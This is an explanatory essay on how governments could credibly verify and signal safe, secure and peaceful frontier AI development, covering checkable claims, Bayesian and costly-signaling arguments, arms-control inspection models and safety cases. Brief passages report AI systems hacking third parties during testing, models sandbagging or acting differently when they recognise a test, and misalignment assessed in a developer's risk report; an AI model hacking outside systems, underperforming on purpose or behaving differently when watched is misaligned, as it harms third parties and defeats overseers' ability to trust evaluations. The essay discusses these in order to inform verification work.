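# How states can credibly demonstrate safe and secure advanced AI development

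## What a state would have to show, and to whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Governments increasingly have to answer for whether developers test their models properly, whether the models could be stolen, and whether anyone intends to use them in an attack. Outsiders can see very little of this for themselves. A demonstrating state is a government that makes claims about AI development under its jurisdiction and offers evidence for them. An observer is anyone who has to decide whether to believe those claims, such as a foreign ministry, an international body or a voter. Verification is the process by which the observer checks those claims.

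In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts this agreement among the most important results of their Beijing summit. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. Neither effort can make much progress unless each side can tell what the other is doing.

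### Building and running a frontier model

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes three ingredients that go into a model: data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the specialised chips that do the calculations). People supply or guide all three.

The developer first trains the model by feeding data through thousands of chips, which adjust a very long list of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts the data well. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and the largest runs take more than 10²⁶. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller scale to shape how it behaves, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Inference is the use of the finished model to do work. The boundaries between these phases shift, and newer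 "reasoning" models do much more of their computing at inference than older ones did.

The weights are files on servers. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model and fine-tune it to undo whatever the developer trained into it.

Testing happens at several points. The developer's own staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and sometimes outside firms or a government AI security institute run more. The model is already running during these tests, so it can cause harm before release. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. If a government's assurances applied only to released products, they would not have covered any of these cases.

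Governments do very little of the work of developing advanced AI. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print cutting-edge chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of those chips, data-centre operators house them, and AI companies do the training and most of the testing. Why, then, should a state vouch for the safety and security of this work?

The state's role matters partly because only a state can compel developers to answer questions. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's frontier AI law as letting companies design their own risk management, since they hold much of the expertise, while empowering public bodies to check what they disclose. The value of these checks depends on who does them and with what powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework under which the federal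 testing centre must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may release the model anyway if the centre misses its deadline. A foreign observer would presumably notice the same weaknesses.

The other reason is that a company can speak only for its own laboratory, while a foreign government will care about the whole territory, including the company's competitors and any military programme the company doesn't know about. The state therefore vouches for its firms and its own projects together, which means auditing itself. Harack and colleagues observe that a government could show its laws, and even its prosecutions, and still have great difficulty showing that no hidden order countermanded them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.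 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that certifies national regulators, with a ban on advanced chip imports for any state that lacks the certificate. Inspectors would then judge the regulator more than the laboratory. That seems more manageable with about five companies per country, though it doesn't address secret military programmes.

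### Safety, security and intent

People often use the word "safe" without distinguishing three assurances. Safety, in the narrower sense, means the system doesn't cause serious harm. Security means nobody steals it or tampers with it. Peaceful intent means its owners don't plan to hurt anyone with it.

A state can have any one of these without the others. A model may reliably refuse to help with weapons, but a thief who steals its weights can fine-tune the refusals away. A well-behaved, well-guarded model could still be used by a unit that plans cyberattacks. Evidence of safety comes mostly from experiments on the model, evidence of security from buildings, networks and staff, and evidence of intent from plans and orders, which a government can change quickly.

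Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wanted a word that would cover all three. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay from before the US election of November 2024, settled on "benignness", because "safety" in AI circles usually suggests accidents and leaves out malice. To accept that a developer or user of AI is benign, outsiders should have high confidence that:

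1. it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that a thief could;
2. its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate;
3. its statements about how people use the technology, and what it forbids, are complete and accurate;
4. it has no current plan to harm others deliberately, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to act.

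The word "complete" matters in this list because a developer can publish ten truthful test results and withhold an eleventh. The clause about warning time matters just as much, since nobody can prove what a government will want in five years. But a government might be able to arrange its AI development so that acting on a change of mind would take months and be visible to others. Nuclear inspectors use similar reasoning when they decide how often to visit a state based on its "breakout time", roughly how long it would need to build a weapon.

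Brundage deliberately defines benignness so that losing a job to AI, or losing a market to another country's AI industry, doesn't count against it. The definition also doesn't help with a military that wants its rivals to be afraid, as some will for deterrence.

This sort of proof is difficult for AI for two reasons, according to Brundage. First, AI is general-purpose, so the same system can do harmless or harmful work, and examining it closely won't settle which. Regulators have been fooled even about narrower products, as when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and made the cars run cleanly only then. Second, the chips are as general-purpose as the models. A satellite can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not whether its hardware is training a weapons planner or answering homework questions. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns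 essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025).

The information that would prove a state's AI development is benign may also reveal trade secrets, private data or military capabilities. Harack and colleagues treat this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and argue that it is more severe in some cases than others. It depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the question at issue, and what the observer's spies already know. If they know everything the inspection would expose, it does no further harm to security. Chip locations illustrate the tradeoff. An observer would want to visit every data centre to count the chips, but a military that regards those chips as part of its strength will see the visit as the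 drafting of a target list. Refusing inspection therefore isn't by itself evidence of cheating, though states that are cheating will refuse too.

Brundage gives three reasons why the task may not be hopeless. AI needs inputs that others can track, especially chips; many of the worst harms would have to pass through physical things such as weapons platforms or DNA synthesis equipment; and people still make the decisions and respond to incentives. But Brundage argues that demonstrating benignness would take far more than any pre-release testing that industry had done at the time of the essay. Brundage also expects that, without believable evidence, developers and militaries will cut corners on safety because they fear others already are.

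### Four kinds of observer

A state's first audience is its own citizens, if only because they vote. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Citizens want to know whether the technology will hurt them and whether companies have told regulators the truth. They also have reason to ask how their own government uses AI, for example whether it uses it to intrude on their privacy. They rarely need to see model weights or a map of the data centres.

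Allies tend to ask whether the chips, research or finished models they hand over will stay where they put them, and whether these could later be used to harm them. Harack and colleagues think this worry is the main limit on agreements to share AI knowledge or resources. They argue that the sending state has to find the risk of misuse tolerable, and that better verification technology would help only marginally. An ally will therefore care a great deal about security, and may already have intelligence channels through which to ask about it.

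Rivals mainly need to know whether a state's restraint is real and whether it covers everything. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that holding back is rational only for a state that is confident the other side is held back too. Vice President Vance raised the same concern in a remark quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), saying he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI work, because China might carry on.

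The two sides have different doubts. Dong, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that China sees an evaluation system centred on closed American models as inseparable from the interests of the firms that make them, while Washington takes little comfort from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider has checked. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, likewise finds Washington unsure of China's aims and Chinese state media accusing the Americans of passing off a blockade as safety. There is some common ground, since Xi Jinping spoke in July 2026 of the need to "forestall loss of control" (excerpted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). American observers can learn from the speech what Beijing says it fears, but it is not evidence of what happens in a Chinese laboratory.

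Most countries have no frontier AI but are still exposed to its risks, many of which the 2023 Bletchley Declaration describes as "inherently international in nature" (quoted in Bucknall and Siddiqui, 2025). These states want to know whether an accident elsewhere will affect them, whether they will get to use the technology, and on whose terms. Dong complains that when Anthropic limited early access to its Mythos model in April 2026, who got it depended more on geopolitical alignment than on safety records. Brundage notes that it is hard for a country to prove it will keep a promise of long-term access to AI over the cloud. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) expresses hope that trusted ways to check claims could both ease an arms race and help spread AI's benefits.

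One set of documents won't serve all four audiences. A detailed report on how testers tried to break into a data centre might be what an ally needs, but a rival would use it as a guide to breaking in.

### From "we develop AI responsibly" to claims that could be false

No discovery could refute the claim "we develop AI responsibly", so no evidence can do much to support it. A checkable claim has to specify its object (such as a model or data centre), the property it has, the period covered, and a finding that would disprove it. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment, suggests similar claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, such as "This compute is only being used for inference and not training". The table gives checkable versions of four claims a government might want to make. The figures and attackers in it are only illustrations.

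| Claim | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| Model M cannot give a novice working help towards a biological weapon | One person gets such help from M |
| The defences around M's weights would stop an organised criminal group | Such a group, or a hired team with the same skills and budget, reaches the weights |
| The model answering users in data centre D is the one that examiners tested | One answer turns out to come from different weights |
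| Nobody in the country carried out an undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP this year | One such run comes to light |

It is harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did, which Harack and colleagues call an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove it has a capability by using it, much as the established way to prove you have a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. To show that it lacks a capability, or that no secret team exists, a state has to gather many kinds of evidence, and some doubt will remain.

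The claim about biological weapons is a negative one, so a single success would disprove it even after a thousand failed attempts had supported it. The failures may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Dong raises the related worry that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* warns against inferring general expert-level mathematical reasoning from success on olympiad problems alone, and the same caution applies to a low score on a biology quiz. A state can instead claim something an observer can check, namely how many hours particular testers spent on particular weights, what tools they had, and how far they got. How well this supports the original claim is open to argument, and developers set out that argument in a safety case.

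A claim that model weights are protected covers both the defences in place and the absence of theft. An inspector can examine locks, encryption and access logs. Showing that nobody has taken the weights is harder, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that data has not been copied, and weights are data. The claim is more accurate if it names the attacker, since defences that stop a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence service. Between rival states, however, the observer may be the government that employs the named intelligence service, and it would be inspecting defences it hopes to defeat.

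The claim that users are getting the tested model means that a particular chip ran particular weights on a particular occasion. Of the four claims, this looks the easiest to prove. Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. The main concern is substitution, as in the Volkswagen case, and Brundage imagines a laboratory that picks a flattering model to show its auditors. "The tested model ran here" is also a much weaker claim than "only tested models ran here". The second means that no untested model ran, and to check it an observer needs a trustworthy record of everything the machines did. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a design that aims to provide one. "In use" should also cover use inside the company, since a model that does AI research for its developer may never go on sale.

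For the claim about training runs, a state would have to show that no run above a set size has taken place anywhere in the country. Size is used as a proxy for danger because there is no better measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that ideally an international body would approve safety cases, but it relies on FLOP thresholds because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that. The proxy becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, since a run below the threshold can then produce a model that once required a run above it.

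An observer has to ask two things about such a claim, whether the declared work follows the rules and whether the declarations are complete. The second is the harder one, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) accordingly treats unauthorised data centres as a violation in their own right, alongside unauthorised training. What helps is that chips are finite. If an observer knows roughly how many a country has and can account for most of them, the remainder puts a ceiling on what could be hidden:

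hidden FLOP ≤ (total chips − accounted chips) × useful FLOP per chip per second × seconds

Suppose 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips are missing from the accounts. Each manages about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so together they would need around 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, or 29 days to reach 10²⁵. The lower the threshold a state picks, therefore, the fewer missing chips an observer can ignore. The example uses 10,000 because *How to Catch a GPU* cites an analysis indicating that outsiders could detect a site of that size. The survey cautions that this is a single analysis, that it doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that active concealment needs more study. The calculation would not hold if a state produced chips secretly. It would also fail if a state split a large run into a thousand small ones across declared sites, although Harack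 and colleagues think random checks on small workloads would catch a major attempt.

### Three approaches to checking

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries might check claims like these. The paper discusses three approaches, which it presents as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The names correspond roughly to families of tools that other writers describe.

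Oversight relies on people with the authority to audit, interview staff, read internal records and protect whistleblowers. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies carry out audits, and that outside checks are still needed when companies report on themselves. Oversight is well suited to examining the defences around model weights, which depend heavily on whether staff follow procedures. It also reveals more to visitors than the other approaches do.

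Mathematical proof reduces how much the parties must trust each other. In the basic method, which an article in Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with a guarantee that the right program ran on the right data. A developer can use this to show, without handing over the weights, that users are getting the model that was tested. The guarantee covers only computations that someone submits for proof, so it would not reveal work done in an undeclared data centre.

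Infrastructure checks are built into the chips, cables and buildings where the computing happens. Amodo is piloting a system that taps the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes some of the work to see whether the results match. Tools of this kind could distinguish training from inference in a declared data centre, which makes them the most promising way to account for large training runs. But somebody has to install them first, and a rival has to believe that they contain no back door. Shih and colleagues themselves say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

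The claim about biological weapons needs all three. Experts have to design the test and try hard to beat it, a proof has to tie the result to a specific set of weights, and equipment in the data centre has to show that only those weights are running.

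## Make the evidence believable to a government that distrusts you

A government will say in public that its developers test their models carefully whether or not they do, because a false claim is as easy to make as a true one and might persuade a rival to relax. Scholars of international relations call this cheap talk. A listener who expects the same statement in either case learns nothing from it, even when the speaker is sincere.

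### How far a piece of evidence should move an observer

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is careful about AI. The state then does something that might count in its favour, such as publishing its testing rules. To judge the step, the observer has to estimate how often careful states would take it and how often careless ones would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, combines these estimates with the starting belief:

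P(careful | step) = P(careful) × P(step | careful) ÷ [P(careful) × P(step | careful) + P(careless) × P(step | careless)]

An observer might start by giving a state a 50% chance of being careful. If careful states publish their rules 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, seeing the state publish raises that chance only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, since most careless states publish too. Letting foreign examiners choose which models to test might be something careful states do 80% of the time and careless ones only 10%. Seeing the state do this would raise the chance from 50% to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. This is much better evidence than publishing rules, even though careful states do it less often, because careless states rarely do it.

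The percentages are invented, and there are too few cases to estimate real ones, but the arithmetic still illustrates how different observers will react. A rival that starts at 10% would rise only to 14% after the published rules alone, or to 47% after the examiners' visit alone, so evidence that satisfies an ally may leave a rival undecided. A state also can't easily make up for weak evidence by offering more of it. Five steps as weak as publishing rules would together count for almost as much as the examiners' visit if careless states decided on each one independently, but a state that has set out to deceive will probably take all five.

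A refusal is also evidence. On the same figures, if the state turns the examiners away, the observer's estimate of the chance that it is careful falls from 50% to about 18%. That assumes careful states would admit examiners 80% of the time, which may be far too high for a state with military secrets in the same building.

### Making a step too expensive to fake

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains how an action can convey information that words cannot. Spence considers an employer who can't see how productive an applicant will be. The employer can see what Spence calls indices, which are attributes that applicants cannot change, and signals, such as education, which applicants can change by spending money, time or effort.

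In Spence's example, less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2. Education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so skips it if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 2 − y*/2 with education, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

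The sorting works because the better applicant gives up less to send the signal. Inviting outside testers and letting them publish whatever they find could create a similar difference between AI developers. A careful developer would lose staff time and perhaps face some embarrassment, while a careless one would also risk having its carelessness exposed. Spence adds that a signal can be informative for one kind of job and useless for another. Expensive protection for a model's weights, for instance, is good evidence of security but not of peaceful intent.

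In Spence's model of job-market signaling, an employer hires many people and later finds out how well they work, so experience corrects its mistaken beliefs about education. But a foreign ministry judging a rival's laboratories has only a handful of cases and may never learn the truth about any of them.

A step can also separate two states that would find it equally burdensome, if they value trust differently. Suppose winning an observer's trust is worth 15 to a careful state, which wants lasting cooperation, and 10 to a careless one, which expects to lose that trust before long. If the step's burden is 12 on the same scale, the careful state would gain 3 by taking it and the careless state would lose 2, so only the careful state takes it. The same is true of any burden between 10 and 15. Below that range both states would take the step, and above it neither would.

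But a restrained state may not value trust more than an aggressive one does. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power has more to gain from trust than a restrained one, because trust stops rivals from attacking before that state can dominate them. If we swap the two numbers, so that trust is worth 15 to the aggressive state and 10 to the restrained one, the aggressive state will accept any sacrifice the restrained state would, and no sacrifice can distinguish them.

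### Sunk costs, tied hands and two later additions

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their statements credible. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they back down, usually because an audience at home will punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

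*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds installment costs, which a state incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs immediately but can partly recover through its later conduct. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four mechanisms to AI. The first three AI examples in the table follow CSET's, and the deposit is an idea from Patell and Guest.

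| Mechanism | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Building facilities to test models |
| Installment cost | Later | None | Keeping accounts of chip use in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test models |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Leaving a deposit that it forfeits on a breach |

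In Quek's experiments, each mechanism could improve credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. This is encouraging for a state that can't send high-cost signals, though experimental subjects have far less at stake than governments.

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs and installment costs both fail against an aggressive state, which can bear them and then do as it likes. Tied hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise were larger than the gain. They doubt it would be, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a state that had become so powerful. A deposit doesn't rely on anyone's disapproval, but it would have to be enormous, and a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial after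 years of rapid AI-driven growth.

They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which a government's leaders are replaced or change their minds, so a signal that was honest when sent no longer describes that government. Nothing a state spends today can rule this out. But Patell and Guest think much weaker measures could be enough if the rival is unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance, or whether the United States would want to use it that way. Most real rivals are probably unsure of both.

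### Taking a risk to reassure a rival

Fearon was mainly interested in threats. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how two rivals who would both prefer to cooperate can convince each other of this. Kydd argues that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. He used the theory to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

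In a simplified example, one government lets a rival's specialists examine an AI training cluster before the rival has opened anything of its own. If the rival reciprocates, the cooperation is worth 15 to a trustworthy host and 10 to an untrustworthy one. If the rival keeps what it has learnt without reciprocating, either host loses 12. When the host puts the chance of reciprocation at 50%, the offer has an expected value of 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 for the trustworthy host and 5 − 6 = −1 for the untrustworthy one, so only the trustworthy host makes it.

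At 40% neither host would make the offer, and at 60% both would, so the offer would no longer distinguish them. The risk therefore has to suit the existing level of trust. If the host shows the visitors less and stands to lose only 8, the offer distinguishes them again at 40%, because it is worth 1.2 to the trustworthy host and −0.8 to the other.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This counts against the view, held by some realists, that states must always assume the worst about each other, which would make such gestures pointless. The experiments don't show how much a government would risk when a mistake could lose it a war.

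### How people have read AI signals so far

In 2023, CSET studied three sets of AI signals: those about military AI, those about "democratic AI" (the American effort to build human rights and privacy into the technology), and those from companies releasing language models. The company cases are dated, but they show how easily an action can fail to persuade even when it involves a sacrifice. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it published a detailed account of the model's risks, known as a system card. Researchers liked it, but it did much less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, but competitors began rushing to catch up, and Google set up a fast track through its internal reviews.

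The report was more favorable to Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. It classed the income Anthropic gave up as an installment cost that made the company's safety commitments more credible. That seems too generous, because a company whose product wasn't ready would also have waited, and outsiders couldn't easily see how much money the delay cost or why Anthropic had chosen it.

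Governments can misread signals too, or send ones they didn't intend. CSET warns that American statements about democratic AI may alienate partners who don't share those principles and invite charges of hypocrisy. Companies and governments also think about costs differently, so it is hard for a foreign observer to know whose intentions a company's action reveals. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that wants to reassure China may therefore have to answer for laboratories it doesn't direct. But companies and governments that act together can send a stronger signal than either alone, according to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*.

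In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise that had constrained it by dropping its commitment to pause development when safety measures fell behind. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. Giving up sales of its most capable model looks like a strong signal of caution, but Dong's complaint about early access shows that not every observer read it that way.

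It would also be unwise to plan a demonstration only for political leaders or only for intelligence agencies, because the two may judge an adversary by different evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* argues that leaders often neglect costly signals in favour of vivid personal impressions, while agencies concentrate on the adversary's military inventory. A frank conversation about AI might therefore reassure a president while the agencies still focus on how many chips the other state has.

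Signals may also help companies that want to be careful but fear losing to less careful competitors. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) compares this with findings in economics and evolutionary biology that signals of cooperative intent can stabilize risky cooperation.

### When inspection reveals too much

A public promise to test every model constrains a government only if someone can find out when it breaks the promise. Between rivals, that usually requires inspections. Why have states so rarely agreed to inspect each other's weapons, when arming is so expensive?

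Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, answer with a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches. The watching state can offer concessions in return for restraint and withdraw them if it catches the other cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if, in slightly simplified notation,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, at which point everyone sees the new weapons. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being punished, k is the cost of trying to arm, and δ measures how much the states care about the future. The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The transparency requirement is the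 lowest τ that satisfies the inequality, and it rises when cheating can succeed faster or brings a larger advantage.

Sometimes the watching state can meet this requirement with its own satellites and spies. Otherwise the other state has to open up to inspectors. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where the air defences are, or which officers might join a coup. The security requirement is the level of openness beyond which the watching state would gain more by using this knowledge, through an attack or an arms build-up, than by keeping the deal.

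If the observer's own intelligence isn't good enough, then, no acceptable level of inspection exists when

lowest τ that deters cheating > highest τ that is safe for the inspected state

Suppose an observer needs a 70% chance of catching an undeclared training run, but any inspection giving more than a 50% chance would also show the observer how to cripple the country's data centres. No inspection schedule would then satisfy both governments. If a less revealing method raised the safe limit to 80%, they could agree on any schedule that gave a 70% to 80% chance of detection.

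Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, some imperfect level of inspection would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle in their model is that the inspector can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns. The main results also hold in an extended version where both states can arm.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, whose intelligence agencies inferred, largely from Iraq's record of hiding its programmes, that they were continuing. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit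 armies and air forces, which inspectors would have had to check. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on inspections once they came to see the danger of exposure as mild.

These cases fit the model well, although the authors chose them. The arms races involved account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the fear of exposure didn't necessarily cause all of that spending.

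How bad the problem is depends on what inspectors have to look at and what else is nearby. Plants that make nuclear material are large and few, while turning that material into a bomb is small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases. Large AI data centres resemble the plants in size and number. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies that have both civilian and military uses, and on this point the comparison with nuclear plants is less reassuring. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and a cluster of AI chips is just as versatile, so military and commercial work may share a building. Moving military work to separate buildings would presumably make the commercial ones easier to open to inspectors, but it would leave the observer more worried about the military ones.

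### Do these problems make each other worse?

Daley (2026) claims in *Proving the Negative* that reducing one problem in verifying AI agreements can worsen another. Daley imagines a US-China agreement under which each side must declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which reveal more and increase the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because better analysis of the same records can reveal both a forbidden run and the pace of a laboratory's experiments. A state must also consider what future AI systems might extract from the data it shares today.

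In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Daley says that the two limits move. Political pressure and faster algorithms raise the level of monitoring the observer needs, while better analysis lowers the level the inspected state can safely allow. This adds to their model, in which the limits stay fixed during negotiations.

The Iraqi case supports the early part of the loop. Fear of exposure led to obstruction, which increased suspicion and the demand for access. I don't think the case supports the claim about better tools, because AI may also improve what a state can see from outside.

 

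If satellite images, power use and purchasing records become enough to expose an undeclared cluster, Coe and Vaynman's model predicts an agreement without inspectors, and the loop never starts. They find this pattern in the Cold War, when better intelligence gathered from outside made the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible. Daley offers no measurements to show whether AI will help observers more than it endangers the states they observe. The loop could also fade out on its own if each restriction on access raised demand for access only slightly.

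Daley disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about why hawks have influence over arms control agreements. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that governments decide politically how much doubt they can accept, as in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Hawks can then present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is worthless. Coe and Vaynman think hawks have this influence only because inspections usually reveal so much that states refuse to allow enough of them. If they are right, inspection methods that protect secrets would also weaken the hawks' case, but if Daley is right, the hawks would find another objection.

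Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from all other information, and so that the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government. Daley also wants experts to test claims about evasion before negotiators' positions become fixed, which would make it harder to invent a new technical doubt whenever agreement is near.

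Much of this argument holds whether or not being first in AI brings a lasting advantage. Inspectors can learn too much, and politicians can exaggerate doubts, even in a race where the lead changes hands every few months. But states' willingness to accept monitoring does depend on whether the advantage lasts. Daley assumes that both states value early warning of what the other is doing, which is plausible if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a large lead did bring lasting dominance, the trailing state would still want warning, but the leader would give away its advantage by providing it.

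Patell and Guest's pessimism about costly signals depends on the same assumption, since an aggressive state gains so much from pretending to show restraint only if it can later dominate its rivals. They note that a rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to hold only until then. Coe and Vaynman's result about harmless inspection is more hopeful, because it holds even when cheating would bring a decisive new capability. But their deal works by rewarding the state that holds back, and a leader that expected permanent dominance would demand a very large reward.

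## Write the case that a system is safe

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. If a state published only test results, observers would have to guess what each one was meant to show. A safety case requires the developer to explain this, which gives sceptical readers specific claims to challenge.

### Reactors, aircraft and "paper safety"

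Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. At the time, most safety regulation consisted of rules that the regulator wrote and companies followed. Buhl and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because it didn't push companies to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. To write a safety case, a company has to make that assessment. Defence, aerospace and, more recently, self-driving car companies have also adopted the method. It appeals to AI researchers partly because nobody yet knows which rules would make a frontier model safe.

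Safety cases can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Safety engineers call such a document "paper safety". A government that wants to reassure a rival has an even stronger motive to produce one like this.

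### How a claim breaks down

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its scope, its objectives, its arguments and its evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give a procedure for writing one about AI:

1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including the monitoring software and the staff as well as the models.
2. Replace "this won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of specific unacceptable outcomes.
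3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the weights.
4. Divide the whole into smaller systems that are easier to analyse.
5. Argue that each of these is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue the same about the ways they could interact.

Authors usually draw the result as a flow chart, with the top claim at the head and the evidence at the bottom.

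The argument linking a claim to its evidence is the part of a safety case that people most often leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. A low test score supports that claim only if someone explains why a model that fails the test would also fail to carry out a real attack.

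Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a full-length example about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The third of the argument's eight main claims is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

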